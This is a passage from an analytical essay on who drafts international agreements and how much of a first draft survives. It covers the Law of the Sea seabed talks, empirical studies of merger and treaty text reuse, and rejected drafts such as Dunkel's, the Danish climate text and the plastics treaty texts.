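Evensen then turned to the seabed. His group met in Geneva for two weeks in February and March 1977, and at the session that began in May he chaired talks on the subject for Engo's committee. These talks produced a draft that the US chief negotiator considered reasonably balanced.

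Amerasinghe and the chairs prepared the composite text as a team, but each chair's judgement prevailed on his own subjects. Amerasinghe said that nobody shared responsibility for anyone else's part, adding that this was no "new doctrine of collective irresponsibility". The text came out on 20 July, five days after the session ended.

According to Richardson's *Law in the Making* (1981), Engo had radically altered the seabed part at the last moment without consulting the United States or any other industrial country. The US delegation praised the text's progress on navigation but complained at the time about "the lack of fair and open processes", in a statement quoted alongside the reprinted United Nations memorandum (1977). In UK Parliament's *Law of the Sea Conference* (1977), a British minister told the House of Commons that the seabed part did not reflect the talks under Evensen and contained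 provisions that the conference had never discussed. One clause limited seabed production to 60% of the annual growth in demand for nickel, which the minister thought might leave little to mine.

Amerasinghe's memorandum gives Engo's reasons. Some delegations feared that private miners would flourish under the temporary system while the Enterprise never got started. Engo therefore required that contracts help the Authority do its job, and added many references to the transfer of technology. Others doubted that a later conference could revise the system, so he wrote a new clause in case that conference failed to agree.

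According to the United Nations memorandum, the chairs also "scrupulously observed" an understanding not to depart from the 1976 text on issues that nobody had negotiated. Both this and the British account can be true, because the understanding let a chair make any change that he thought would help to bring about agreement on issues that delegates had discussed without agreeing. The review of the mining system was one of those issues. Engo could therefore surprise many delegates with his clause on it, which the memorandum itself calls a new proposal, without breaking the understanding.

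Aguilar had the same freedom and used it more cautiously. When a group of states proposed a precise definition of the outer edge of the continental shelf, he left it out, although he knew of no generally acceptable alternative. When landlocked and coastal states came close to a compromise on fishing but ran out of time, he kept the old articles, as the landlocked group preferred.

### The rule on later revisions

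The conference took this freedom away in April 1978. Under the decision in the United Nations' *Reports of the Committees and Negotiating Groups* (1978), changes had to come out of the negotiations, and neither the president nor a committee chair could introduce one alone. A change first had to be presented to the full conference, where it needed "widespread and substantial support", and it had to offer a much better prospect of consensus. An earlier version of the decision called for approval by an "overwhelming majority", which sounds more like a vote. The decision also made the president and chairs jointly responsible for revisions. Its wording reads like a direct response to the events of July 1977, though it does not mention them.

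The composite text thus became a full standing text. As a minority, the industrial countries might have expected to have to accept Engo's version.

Seven negotiating groups took on the hardest issues. Koh ran the mining finance group in three stages, first with the full group of about 140 delegations, then with about 30 experts, and finally with four negotiators, from Argentina, Mauritius, Pakistan and the United States. In 1977 Engo left the figures for miners' payments blank. By 1980 the draft contained a complete schedule, including a yearly fee of $1 million before production began and a share of profits that rose with the return on investment.

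Richardson counted 120 significant changes in favour of the Western industrial countries over about three years, and 15 against them. He was defending his own work, and a count gives a trivial change the same weight as a vital one. Still, the direction is clear, and several of the changes were large. By 1980 the Authority had to approve any plan that met the published criteria. The most sensitive Council decisions required consensus, which gave the industrial countries more protection than Pinto had offered them in 1975.

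Their ability to mine without a treaty explains much of this. In January 1978 Richardson said publicly that the United States would rather have no treaty than a bad one, and that mining could go ahead either way. He also suggested a "mini-treaty" among the countries that had the technology. The United States and West Germany passed their own seabed mining laws in 1980. The Group of 77 protested loudly, but that year's session settled the dispute over Council decisions. A majority can defend a standing text against amendment, but the Enterprise would have had little money or equipment if the countries that were supposed to provide them had stayed out.

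### The vote of April 1982

Delegates hoped to finish in 1981. That March President Ronald Reagan's new administration announced a review of the whole draft and dismissed the acting head of its delegation. In January 1982 Reagan said that most of the draft was acceptable and set six conditions for Part XI, which covered the seabed.

Several speakers at a symposium in Berkeley that February had played central roles in the talks. The published proceedings, *Perspectives on U.S. Policy Toward the Law of the Sea* (Buderi and Caron 1985), include a speech by the US representative, James Malone, and a reply by Engo. Malone attacked the production limit as an artificial restraint on supply. Engo answered that the limit followed from principles the General Assembly had adopted without objection in 1970, including one that seabed mining should do as little harm as possible to countries that mined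 on land. In his view, the Americans were reopening premises that their own delegations had helped to negotiate.

According to Buderi's introduction, most countries at the final session judged the treaty against the negotiating text, so the American proposals looked to them like an assault on nine years of work. This resembles the anchoring that psychologists find with prices, but it also had a practical basis. Each clause was part of a trade, and a delegation that reopened one clause could expect others to reopen theirs.

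The United States arrived with 66 pages of amendments. A group of 12 smaller developed countries, including Canada, Australia and the Nordic states, spent the last weeks looking for a compromise and failed. Alan Beesley, the Canadian who chaired the drafting committee, believed the group had come very close. *The Negotiating Strategy of UNCLOS III* (Beesley, 1983) estimates that negotiators had settled at least 97% of the articles by consensus.

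On 30 April 1982, the conference held a vote at the request of the United States and adopted the Convention by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. Israel, Turkey and Venezuela joined the United States in voting no, while Britain, West Germany and the Soviet Union were among those that abstained. In December, 117 states signed on the first day, but the United States, Britain and West Germany did not. Since the Convention allows almost no reservations, they could not join it without accepting Part XI.

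For these countries, Part XI had the problem described in the three-state example. It was safe from amendment but unacceptable to parties whose membership mattered.

### What the 1994 Agreement undid

By late 1993 enough states had ratified the Convention for it to enter into force a year later, but nearly all of them were developing countries. The UN Secretary-General had been holding informal consultations to bring in the rest. In July 1994 these consultations led to an agreement on the "implementation" of Part XI that in substance rewrote it. Where the Agreement and Part XI conflict, the Agreement prevails.

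| Issue | Draft treaty, 1980–82 | US objection, 1982 | Agreement of 1994 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | Ceiling based on the trend in nickel consumption | Holds back supply | Ceiling removed |
| Technology | Miners must sell theirs to the Enterprise on fair terms | A forced sale | Obligation removed |
| Enterprise | Member states finance its start | Unfair advantage over private miners | Duty to fund its first mine removed; it must begin with joint ventures |
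| Council | Interest groups choose their own members | No guaranteed American seat | A seat for the largest economy, meaning the United States |
| Later amendment | A review conference can bind all members | Changes without the Senate's consent | Special review procedure removed |

Almost every change answered an objection that Malone had raised twelve years earlier. Few losers in a drafting contest recover so much. One cause was the refusal by the United States and its allies. Another was that the Cold War had ended and many governments that had once favoured state-run industry now preferred markets. Mining had also not begun. In 1978 Richardson thought it might start in the mid or late 1980s, but according to Kikugawa it still had not started in 1999. Concessions were easier to make once the expected revenue was further off.

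Some of the old structure remained. The seabed is still the common heritage of mankind, and an Authority still governs it. Applicants for the main mineral still identify a second area that the Authority can reserve, an idea the US delegation brought to Geneva in 1975. The Authority's seat is in Jamaica, where Engo's first text had placed it because the Group of 77 wanted it there. Malta and Fiji later offered to host it, but Jamaica kept the seat, although being named in the first text may not be the reason.

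The Agreement made wide membership possible. By November 2014 the Convention had 166 parties, including the European Union. The United States signed the Agreement in 1994 but still had not joined the Convention thirty years later, although a Council seat was reserved for it.

### How much the chairs' drafting mattered

Koh and his compatriot Shanmugam Jayakumar, whose account the United Nations retrospective summarises, consider the chairs' power enormous and unprecedented in the organisation. They say delegations could not easily alter a text once it was out, and the chairs largely decided whether to revise it. This describes 1975 to 1977 well, but after April 1978 the chairs no longer had that discretion, because they could not revise a text without broad support.

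Buzan makes the more limited claim that a single negotiating text, though it has no formal status, is "likely to have a substantial influence" on the result because it pulls states away from their separate starting positions. But he adds that it is useful only if it reflects the main trends of opinion. On that view, a chair gains influence by staying close to what delegates already want. The economic zone fits this description, as do Engo's texts of 1975 and 1977, which were close to the majority's position but too far from that of a minority that could leave.

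Aguilar's unused draft provides the nearest thing to a controlled comparison. Miles reports that Galindo Pohl's 1975 text was not strikingly different from the one Aguilar had withheld the year before. If two chairs from different countries wrote much the same articles, it probably mattered little which of them drafted. But the evidence is second-hand, and Galindo Pohl may have had Aguilar's draft to work from.

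Miles was the harshest critic of the process. He blamed a cumbersome decision system and thought it a major error to negotiate the entire law of the sea at once. He also argued that coastal states had captured the Group of 77 and, through it, the revised text of 1976, at the expense of landlocked states, distant-water fishing fleets and marine scientists. He expected the conference to fail and saw no prospect of a universal solution, but five years later it adopted a treaty that most countries eventually joined. He was closer to right about who gained, since coastal states did secure the exclusive economic zone and the rule that research there requires their consent.

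Capture of the text only partly explains that. Coastal states were already claiming 200 miles, and no treaty could easily have made them give up those claims. In terms of the proposal models, they had moved the status quo. The landlocked states could neither claim a zone nor credibly threaten to walk out, so whoever drafted the text could easily have disappointed them.

The chairs' clearest achievement was to replace many rival proposals with one text. Without it, a conference of this size might never have reached a treaty. They also settled the wording of many clauses that nobody had a strong reason to reopen. On the seabed, Engo's choices forced the industrial countries into years of argument and helped turn them against Part XI. But by 1980 those countries had recovered more on voting than Pinto's draft would have given them, and by 1994 they had recovered most of the rest. They were able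 to do so because they had the capital and the machines, and could wait.

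## How much of a draft survives in signed agreements

Studies of many agreements can show whether drafters do better on average, which a single case such as the Law of the Sea conference cannot. The most direct evidence comes from company mergers, because American companies often disclose whose lawyers wrote the first draft.

### Mergers drafted by buyers and by sellers

Badawi and de Fontenay examined 842 agreements signed between 2007 and 2016 to buy publicly traded American companies. Such a company usually needs its shareholders' approval, so it sends them a history of the negotiations, which in most cases identifies the side that drafted the agreement. Buyers drafted 422 of the agreements and sellers drafted 420, although many lawyers had believed that the buyer nearly always did the drafting.

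The overall split was even, but who wrote the draft depended on the kind of sale. Companies that offered themselves to several bidders wrote the draft 90% of the time, because bids are easier to compare when every bidder has marked up the same text. In the 35 auctions where the buyer drafted, the buyer was often trying to end the bidding early by offering a text it was ready to sign. When a company negotiated with a single buyer, the buyer drafted 79% of the time. Comparing all seller-drafted agreements with all buyer-drafted ones would mostly have measured the effect of holding an auction, so Badawi and de Fontenay analysed the two kinds of sale separately.

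Among the single-buyer sales, sellers who drafted might still have differed from sellers who did not. To reduce this problem, the researchers estimated how likely each deal was to have a seller-written draft, given its value, the form of payment, the type of buyer, the governing law, the seller's industry and the premium over the earlier share price, which was a rough measure of the seller's bargaining power. They matched each of 88 seller-drafted deals with two buyer-drafted deals that had a similar estimated likelihood. The two groups were close on all six characteristics after matching.

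The comparison covered four terms, all about how one side can get out of a merger between signing and completion. The ranges in the table show results with and without controls for year and industry. The last column divides each result by the standard deviation of that term across all 488 single-buyer deals.

| Term | What it does | Change when the seller drafts | Statistically significant? | In standard deviations |
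|---|---|---|---|---|
| Termination fee | Seller pays it to leave, for instance for a better offer | 0.13 to 0.17% of deal value lower | No | 0.12 to 0.14 |
| Reverse termination fee | Buyer pays it if, for instance, it cannot finance the purchase | 0.62% of deal value higher | Only without the controls | 0.24 |
| Go-shop period | Seller may look for other bids after signing | 3.3 to 3.6 days longer | Yes | 0.25 to 0.27 |
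| Material-adverse-change clause | Buyer may leave without paying if the seller's business suffers serious harm | 0.61 to 0.66 points better for the seller | Yes | 0.24 to 0.26 |

Most agreements had no go-shop period, and those that had one allowed about 37 days on average. The extra 3.6 days could therefore mean that an additional one in ten sellers got a period of the usual length and the rest got no extra time.

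Badawi and de Fontenay scored each agreement's material-adverse-change clause by adding one point for each standard exception that protects the seller, such as wars, recessions and changes in the law, and subtracting one for each phrase that widens the buyer's right to leave the deal. The average single-buyer deal scored 11, and writing the first draft shifted the score by about two-thirds of a point in the drafter's favor.

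Only 14% of agreements make an exception to the material adverse change clause for facts already disclosed to the buyer or the public. The exception rarely matters, since the Delaware court that hears many of the largest merger disputes had never found that a material adverse change had occurred until 2018. That year it let the buyer abandon the $4.75 billion purchase of the drug maker Akorn, but suggested that the result might have been different if the agreement had included the exception.

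### The cost of haggling over words

Badawi and de Fontenay conclude that anchoring does not explain this pattern, because an anchor should affect numbers at least as strongly as words, yet drafting had no reliable effect on the fees. Bargaining power does not seem to explain it either, since it should have improved all four terms. The most experienced law firms were also not clearly more likely to draft.

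They favour the explanation that negotiating every clause takes time, during which news of the deal may leak or a rival bidder may appear. The side that did not draft therefore argues over the money and accepts much of the rest. Its lawyers have a similar incentive, because a client will notice a high fee immediately but may never notice a missing exception.

The last column of the table weakens the case against anchoring. Relative to its normal variation, the reverse termination fee moved about as much as the two terms with significant results. Controlling for year and industry changed the estimate only from 0.618 to 0.617 and made it slightly less precise. On a $2 billion merger, the estimated effect would be about $12 million. The figures are nearly as consistent with a small advantage on three of the four terms as with an advantage in wording alone.

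Another reason for doubt is that the two sides often agree the fees in a short preliminary document before anyone drafts the full agreement, in which case the draft cannot influence them. Badawi and de Fontenay reply that in auctions the sides negotiate only through the agreement itself, and that drafting had no significant effect on fees there either. But the auction comparison includes only 25 buyer-drafted deals. Its estimates for the reverse fee, 0.2 to 0.4% of deal value, have a margin of error of about one percentage point, so it could easily miss an effect of 0.6 points.

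The merger study comes closer to showing causation than the treaty studies below, because it compares agreements that one side drafted with similar agreements the other side drafted. But a seller in no hurry might both insist on drafting and hold out for better terms, and matching on the six characteristics would not control for its patience.

If the time and effort of haggling are the main cause of the first drafter's advantage, treaty drafters may have that advantage too, since most treaty clauses look more like the material-adverse-change clause than like a fee. But merger lawyers work to a tight timetable, while delegations may spend years on a text.

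### How researchers measure copying

The large studies of treaties measure text survival, using software that counts shared wording. A common measure is Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of items that appear in both texts by the number that appear in either:

Jaccard similarity = items in both texts ÷ items in at least one text

The items compared can be single words or short sequences of words. Suppose Northland's draft of the river treaty reads "Northland shall notify Southland ten days ahead", and the signed treaty reads "Northland shall notify Southland five days ahead". The two sentences share six of the eight different words they contain, so their similarity is 75% by this method, though other methods give different results.

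| Method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Single words | 6 ÷ 8 | 75% |
| Single words plus sequences of two and three words | 12 ÷ 24 | 50% |
| Share of the treaty's words in matching runs of at least five words | 0 ÷ 7 | 0% |

The last method finds nothing because the longest run of words the sentences share, "Northland shall notify Southland", is only four words long. All three results come from the same edit, which halves the notice period. Changing "ten" to "eleven" instead would produce the same three results, although Southland would care much less.

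The length of the texts also affects the percentage. A treaty made by joining two equally long models with no words in common would be only 50% similar to each, even though the negotiators had copied every word. Percentages from different studies are therefore hard to compare, and a high percentage does not show that two texts have the same effect.

### States' model investment treaties

In a bilateral investment treaty, two states promise to protect each other's investors, who can usually take the host government to international arbitration if it breaks the promise. Many states publish a model treaty and send it to the other side at the start of talks. The other side brackets the text it cannot accept. If it has its own model, the two sides combine the models instead.

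In *Bureaucratic capacity and preference attainment in international economic negotiations*, Berge and Stiansen (2022) compared 62 English-language model treaties from 42 countries with 727 signed treaties by counting single words and sequences of two and three words. They also interviewed 63 negotiators from 34 countries, who confirmed that a model represents what its author wants. A Czech official called his country's model its "best-case scenario". Negotiators kept the most text from the American model of 2004 and the least from China's model of 1984.

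The researchers found that a state keeps more of its model when its civil service is better organised than the other side's. They estimate that when a state rated 4 on a four-point scale of bureaucratic quality negotiates with a state rated 2, the treaty will be about 14 percentage points closer to the first state's model than if both were rated 4. In the same calculation, an economy ten times as large as the other side's brings the treaty about 11 points closer.

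The interviews suggest how good administration helps. American negotiators report to committees drawn from many agencies and find it difficult to depart from their model, which gives them a believable reason to refuse changes. In Canada, one bureau both negotiates investment treaties and defends the country when investors sue, so its negotiators know which phrases have caused trouble. India divides these jobs between two ministries that rarely coordinate. Some officials also gain more personally from signing many treaties than from signing good ones, and a weak administration is less likely to stop them.

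These results support the power explanation of text survival, but they show that power includes more than economic size. China and Italy kept relatively little of their models despite their large economies, while Austria, Denmark, Finland and Sweden kept relatively much with smaller ones. A government can't easily enlarge its economy before a negotiation, but it can train and retain specialists.

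Berge and Stiansen say they have not proved causation. Some unmeasured feature of well-run states might explain both their administration and their success in negotiations. The researchers tried to address this problem by using the gap between men's and women's education to predict bureaucratic quality, but the gap predicted it too weakly to establish causation. States that use model treaties also tend to be richer and better run than those that don't.

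Treaties can also influence models. A Lithuanian negotiator said that "after each negotiation our model was slightly improved". The researchers sometimes matched a treaty with a model published up to five years later, since states may use a model privately before releasing it. Some of the similarity may therefore come from states copying treaty language into their models.

When both sides had a model, Berge and Stiansen removed the wording the two models shared and repeated the analysis. The main results stayed much the same. This makes one version of the foresight explanation less likely, because the remaining text did not survive merely by appearing in both models.

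The other result concerns talks in which only one state brings a model. Negotiators said these talks usually start from that model, so the state that brings it should keep more of its text than a state whose counterpart also has one. In the basic calculation the difference was 0.6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about six points. The researchers included this comparison only as a control, and wording common to both models could hide a real difference. Still, it is the closest measure in their data of the value of supplying the first text, and it shows no sign of a large advantage.

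### Copying between trade agreements

In 2008 Canada and Peru signed a trade agreement with a chapter on government purchasing, whose annexes list the goods and services covered in Canada and in Colombia. Canada was also negotiating with Colombia, and the two signed an agreement a week later. Allee and Elsig (2015), in *Are the Contents of International Treaties Copied-and-Pasted?*, give the reference to Colombia as an example of careless copying. The mistake gave nobody an advantage, but it is unusually good evidence that reuse shaped the wording of a treaty, since neither foresight nor power would explain why Peru's agreement refers to Colombia.

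Allee and Elsig compared 211 two-party trade agreements signed between 1954 and 2009 with agreements that already existed or appeared in the same year. They counted runs of at least five matching words. The median agreement shared 69% of its text with its closest match. The average was lower (58%) because a minority of agreements shared almost nothing with any other. Albania's 2003 agreements with Moldova and with Bosnia and Herzegovina were 99% the same.

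The results did not change much with the definition of a match. The average overlap rose by seven points when the researchers counted runs of three words and fell by ten when they required a whole matching sentence. However, they left out most annexes and the longest agreements, which their software could not handle, so their figures provide little evidence about a treaty of several hundred pages.

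The heaviest copying usually occurred when a state or bloc reused its own earlier treaty with a new partner. The European Community's 1973 agreement with Norway, for example, shared 93% of its text with the one it had signed with Switzerland and Liechtenstein the year before. Allee and Elsig suggest that the party common to both treaties may have imposed its terms, that the earlier agreement may have set a precedent without anybody intending it, or that officials may have wanted to save time. Their method measures how much text survived and cannot be used to determine which explanation is right.

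The abstract of the published version, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are the Contents of International Treaties Copied and Pasted?* (2019), reports at least 100 agreements that take 80% or more of their contents from a single earlier treaty. According to the abstract, copying is most common among governments with little capacity and among powerful states that want to spread their rules. Claire Peacock, Karolina Milewicz and Duncan Snidal, however, analysed 348 trade agreements from 1989 to 2009 and found that negotiators reuse standard wording mainly for efficiency and not purely to gain at the other side's expense, according to PoliSciData's summary.

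A small ministry may accept a large neighbour's template because it has no time to write its own, and still end up with the neighbour's preferred rules. In the river talks, Southland might save six months of legal work by signing Northland's standard text, but it would also be accepting the ten-day clause.

Convenience is a harder explanation to accept for the Trans-Pacific Partnership. *Who Wrote the TPP?* reports Todd Allee and Andrew Lugg's finding that the agreement's most controversial chapters drew heavily on American agreements. Governments are unlikely to have overlooked those chapters, so American power remains a possible cause.

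Investment treaties show the same imbalance. *Main Act or Side Show?* (Alschner, Elsig and Wüthrich, 2022) describes earlier work by Wolfgang Alschner and Dmitriy Skougarevskiy that divides states into rule-makers and rule-takers. Developed states use their national models to sign nearly the same treaty with many developing countries. Similarity among one developed state's treaties sometimes exceeds 95%. The average across all bilateral investment treaties is 32%, and a few pairs share as little as 5%. A developing country with several rich partners can therefore end up with several quite different sets of obligations that it did not write.

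### Models written by outside institutions

A model can also come from an organisation that will not sign the treaty. Alschner and colleagues tested how much of the models from six institutions appeared in 3,112 bilateral investment treaties and 175 related agreements. The institutions included the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, and the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), a non-governmental organisation.

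No state copied an institution's model as a whole. Measured by single words, models and later treaties were 30% similar on average, with averages for individual models ranging from 22% to 37%. Investment treaties were slightly more similar to one another, at 32% on average. An institution's publication of a model was therefore of very little use in predicting the overall wording of the next treaty.

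The closest match to any model was a 2008 agreement of the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS), with 55% similarity. Among ordinary two-state treaties, the closest was a 1989 treaty between Hungary and Kuwait. It was 47% similar to a model by the Asian-African Legal Consultative Committee, an intergovernmental body of developing countries. But the committee had based that model largely on existing treaties, so the similarity may not reflect the model's influence.

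Single clauses did better. The OECD's Draft Convention on the Protection of Foreign Property, published in 1967, contained several phrases that later became common.

| Phrase in the 1967 draft | Treaties that contain it | First appearance |
|---|---|---|
| "fair and equitable treatment" | 2,744 | 1950 |
| "protection and security" | 1,911 | 1950 |
| "by unreasonable or discriminatory measures" | 760 | 1971 |
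| "shall at all times ensure fair and equitable treatment" | 107 | 1978 |
| "most constant protection and security" | 43 | 1950 |

The dates matter more than the totals in judging the draft's influence. Treaty-makers were already writing "fair and equitable treatment" in 1950, so the OECD did not invent it, though its draft may have helped make it standard. The two phrases that first appeared after 1967 are better evidence, but a government that used them may have copied them from another treaty without reading the OECD's draft.

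The influence of the IISD's 2006 model agreement is easier to trace. One article would let people sue investors in the investors' home countries for serious harm in the host country. Alschner and colleagues found no such provision in any earlier investment treaty. The 2008 ECOWAS agreement copied the article, and Morocco and Nigeria copied it word for word in their 2016 treaty. That treaty's article on corporate social responsibility was also 76% similar to the IISD's.

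Only copying plausibly explains the wording here, and the source was an outside organisation. The model is therefore a rare example of a successful seed document, a text that outsiders write in the hope that negotiators will borrow from it. But the IISD also advises developing countries on investment law, and Alschner and colleagues think it may have helped to draft both agreements. If so, its advisers may have mattered as much as the document. Few treaties have adopted the new clauses.

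### Words without influence and influence without words

The share of a draft's wording that survives can overstate the draft's influence. In 1974 developing countries used their majority in the UN General Assembly to declare that a state that seized foreign property owed "appropriate compensation", by which they meant an amount that could be lower than market value. The Asian-African Legal Consultative Committee put the phrase into one of its models in 1984.

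The phrase later appeared in 73 investment treaties, but with a different meaning. France and China used it in a 1984 treaty and added an annex that set compensation at the investment's real value. The World Bank's 1992 guidelines defined "appropriate" compensation by reference to fair market value. Counting words would make the phrase look like a success for the developing countries, although its opponents had adopted it and reversed its purpose.

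The same measure can also miss influence. In 1969 the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), which offers arbitration between investors and states, published model clauses for referring disputes to it. Governments largely ignored the wording. The closest match, in a later treaty between Portugal and Tunisia, was only 58% similar. Yet 2,373 agreements now provide for ICSID arbitration. ICSID staff had travelled widely to promote the idea, and governments adopted it in their own words.

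Alschner and colleagues therefore give more weight to long identical passages, especially when no earlier treaty contains them, than to overall similarity.

### Why tax treaties copy more

The OECD has written one model for investment treaties and another for tax treaties, which prevent two countries from taxing the same income twice. States have signed thousands of each kind, nearly all between two parties, but the models fared very differently. Alschner and colleagues report research by Elliott Ash and Omri Marian, who found that tax treaties took about 70% of their text from the OECD's model on a yearly average. (Elsewhere they give the range as 50 to 70%.) The figure for a rival United Nations model was 60%, partly because that model had borrowed from the OECD's.

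Ash and Marian used a somewhat different measure, so the size of the gap between the two fields is uncertain, but the gap is probably real. Similarity to the tax models also rose over time, while similarity to the investment models stayed roughly level until the last decade.

Alschner and colleagues explain the gap mainly by competition between models. In tax, officials meet regularly at the OECD to compare experience and update its model, and even the main rival model follows it closely. In investment, some institutions wrote models that favoured investors and others favoured host states, so no single text became the obvious starting point. Trade resembles tax in that the World Trade Organization's agreements serve as an unofficial template for smaller ones.

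The OECD's investment draft also had weaker support from the beginning. The OECD had hoped to make it a multilateral treaty, but the United States did not back the plan and southern European members opposed it. Rich states then wrote their own national models and had less use for one written by an institution. Tax negotiators may also have had more reason to want uniform wording, because a company operating in twenty countries benefits when their treaties use the same definitions.

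Competition between models explains the pattern well, but this is still an interpretation, because there are too few fields to separate the effect of rival models from the effects of regular meetings, updating and early political support. These factors could also reinforce one another. For example, officials who meet every year to revise a text have a reason to use it at home, and their use of it makes a rival less attractive.

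As states began to revise their investment treaties in the 2010s, the institutions in the study stopped publishing complete models. In 2012 the UN's trade and development agency, UNCTAD, published a list of options for each clause, ranging from wording that favours investors to wording that favours states, and told governments that the list was not a model. By 2019 UNCTAD was citing states' adoption of some of these options as evidence that its tools were shaping modern treaties. But the options covered every side of the argument, so almost any new treaty would contain some of them.

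## Why some first drafts are rejected

Researchers who compare drafts with signed agreements leave out the drafts that nobody signed. This creates selection bias, which can make an irrelevant feature of a draft look like a cause of success.

Suppose researchers study ten treaties and find that an official chair wrote the first draft of nine. They might advise every conference to leave the drafting to its chair. But suppose ten other conferences failed, and an official chair wrote the draft at nine of those too. Then:

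Success rate with a chair's draft = 9 ÷ (9 + 9) = 50%

Success rate without one = 1 ÷ (1 + 1) = 50%

The chair made no difference, but studying only the ten treaties would not reveal that. Researchers can avoid this mistake by asking the same questions about failures as about successes: who authorised the drafter, when the text appeared, whether the main groups could find their positions in it, and what they would lose by refusing it.

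### The Dunkel draft, 1991

In 1986 governments began the Uruguay Round, a negotiation to extend the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the treaty that then governed most world trade. They meant to finish in Brussels in December 1990, but the meeting broke down, mainly over farm subsidies. Arthur Dunkel, the Swiss head of the GATT secretariat, had the authority to assemble a text because he also chaired the committee of officials that ran the talks. On 20 December 1991, after another year of negotiation, he issued a complete draft of more than 400 pages.

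The draft recorded what negotiators had agreed on, and Dunkel and the chairs of the negotiating groups wrote compromises for the rest. Countries that exported services and patented goods would get new rules to protect both, while exporters of food and clothing would get lower farm subsidies and an end to textile quotas. The draft gave each main group something it wanted along with something it had resisted.

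Within days the European Community, the forerunner of the European Union, called the draft's farm provisions unacceptable, and the draft looked like a failure. But in January 1992 negotiators agreed to keep working from the text and to consider adjustments only at specific points, which made it a standing text. They still had to negotiate each country's tariff cuts, and they made some notable changes to the rules.

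| Subject | Dunkel's draft, 1991 | Agreements signed in 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidised farm exports | Volume cut by 24% | Volume cut by 21% |
| Domestic farm support | Cut by 20% for each product | Cut by 20% for farming as a whole, with some direct payments exempt |
| Duties on unfairly cheap imports | Rules to stop exporters evading the duties | Those rules dropped, and more deference to national authorities |
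| Patents and copyright | Full set of rules | Almost the same |
| New institution | Multilateral Trade Organization | World Trade Organization |

The farm changes came mainly from a deal between the United States and the European Community, made at Blair House in Washington in November 1992. The United States also pressed for the changes on import duties and for the new name. The parties that reopened the text were the two largest traders, and the agreement would have been nearly worthless without them.

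Smaller countries found it harder to refuse the Uruguay Round draft. They had to accept the agreements as one package, and the United States and the European Community planned to leave the old GATT once the World Trade Organization existed. A country that stayed out of the new organisation would have lost the tariff commitments that the United States and the Community had made to it. Indian farmers protested against the draft in large numbers, but India signed the agreements.

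Along with Dunkel's drafting, the Community's farm policy reform of May 1992 contributed to the outcome. The Community acted partly because the old policy cost so much, and the reform made the subsidy cuts easier to accept. But without a complete text, governments would have found it harder to see what they would get in return for those cuts.

### The Danish text, 2009

Denmark hosted the UN climate conference in Copenhagen in December 2009. Two official working groups had produced long drafts full of brackets, and more than a hundred heads of state and government were coming to conclude a deal. The Danish prime minister's office wrote its own short agreement, which no UN body had requested, and showed it in confidence to a limited number of governments. *The Guardian* published a leaked version on 8 December, the second day of the conference.

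The text aimed to limit warming to two degrees Celsius and to halve global emissions by 2050, with rich countries cutting theirs by 80%. The G8 group of large industrial economies had endorsed the same figures that July. The draft also expected developing countries, apart from the poorest, to commit to their own action. Many developing countries feared that such an agreement would replace the Kyoto Protocol, under which only rich countries had binding targets. Critics also thought the draft would give the World Bank too much control over climate finance.

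Lumumba Di-Aping, the Sudanese diplomat who spoke for the Group of 77, denounced both the contents of the Danish text and its secrecy. The head of the UN climate secretariat replied that it was an informal paper. Denmark never formally proposed it. When the Danes tried to introduce another text in the second week, developing countries objected that it had come from outside the official process.

On the last day of the 2009 climate conference, the leaders of the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa worked out most of the three-page Copenhagen Accord. The Accord kept the two-degree limit and dropped the target for 2050. Bolivia, Sudan, Tuvalu, Venezuela and a few others refused to adopt it, so the conference only "took note" of it. A year later, in Cancún, governments adopted much of its content over Bolivia's objection.

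Several ideas from the Danish text appear in the Cancún decisions, though one of them, the two-degree limit, was older than the text. The leak had made negotiators suspicious of anything Denmark wrote, so the draft may have done Denmark more harm than good even though some of its content survived.

### The plastics texts, 2024 to 2026

Luis Vayas Valdivieso of Ecuador had a much better claim to draft than the Danes, because he was the elected chair of the committee negotiating the plastics treaty and had circulated a text in Busan, South Korea, on 1 December 2024. Delegates resumed work in Geneva on 5 August 2025 and spent the first week in small groups, which produced a heavily bracketed document.

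The groups closed on 13 August, a day before the session was due to end (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Daily report for 13 August 2025*, 2025). That afternoon Vayas presented a new draft. He planned to hear delegations' views, revise the text and send it to the lawyers by the end of the next day (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2025).

The new draft set no limit on plastic production and no controls on the chemicals in plastics, although about 100 countries wanted to address both. Over 80 countries rejected it outright, according to Down To Earth's *Global plastics treaty talks hit rock bottom on last day* (2025). In its statement *Global Plastics Treaty talks hit setback* (2025), the conservation organisation IUCN accepted that a chair may propose new text but called this one a significant retreat from the December 2024 text.

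Oil producers objected from the other side. The Nation Thailand's *Global plastics pact stalls, petroleum producers reject plastic reduction* reports that Saudi Arabia and Kuwait thought the latest draft leaned too heavily on other countries' views and considered production outside the treaty's scope. Vayas issued a revision just before 1 a.m. on 15 August, but it did not satisfy the countries that wanted an ambitious treaty either, according to Agence Europe's *Resumption of negotiations for a ‘plastic pollution treaty’ ended in another failure* (2025), and the session ended without an agreement.

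The committee adjourned without an agreed draft to return to. IISD's *Compromise eludes negotiators leaving plastic treaty in the balance* counts four versions in front of delegates at that point: the Busan text, the bracketed document and Vayas's two proposals. Nobody had decided which one the others would amend.

The proposal models help explain why a compromise was so hard to write. A state whose ideal is the status quo will accept no limit, and the oil producers were close to this position on production. A chair who needed their consent had to leave production limits out or offer something valuable in exchange, and the countries that wanted limits saw little reason to sign a text without them.

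In February 2026 the committee elected a new chair, Julio Cordano of Chile, who invited delegations to an informal meeting in Nairobi from 30 June to 3 July (Jennifer D., *Traité plastique*, 2026). The first public document since the talks collapsed in Geneva appeared that August. A scientific expert thought it pointed to a weaker treaty, according to Premium Beauty News' *Plastic pollution* (2026).

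Cordano has since revised the document, which he calls an "aid to negotiations". It offers alternative wordings for each side to choose from. According to KSL's *Plastics treaty chair seeks common ground as countries divided over plastic-production limits*, an Associated Press report, a new article on scope includes language that delegates could use to rule out production limits. Another option, which the industry opposes, would phase out products that contain chemicals of concern.

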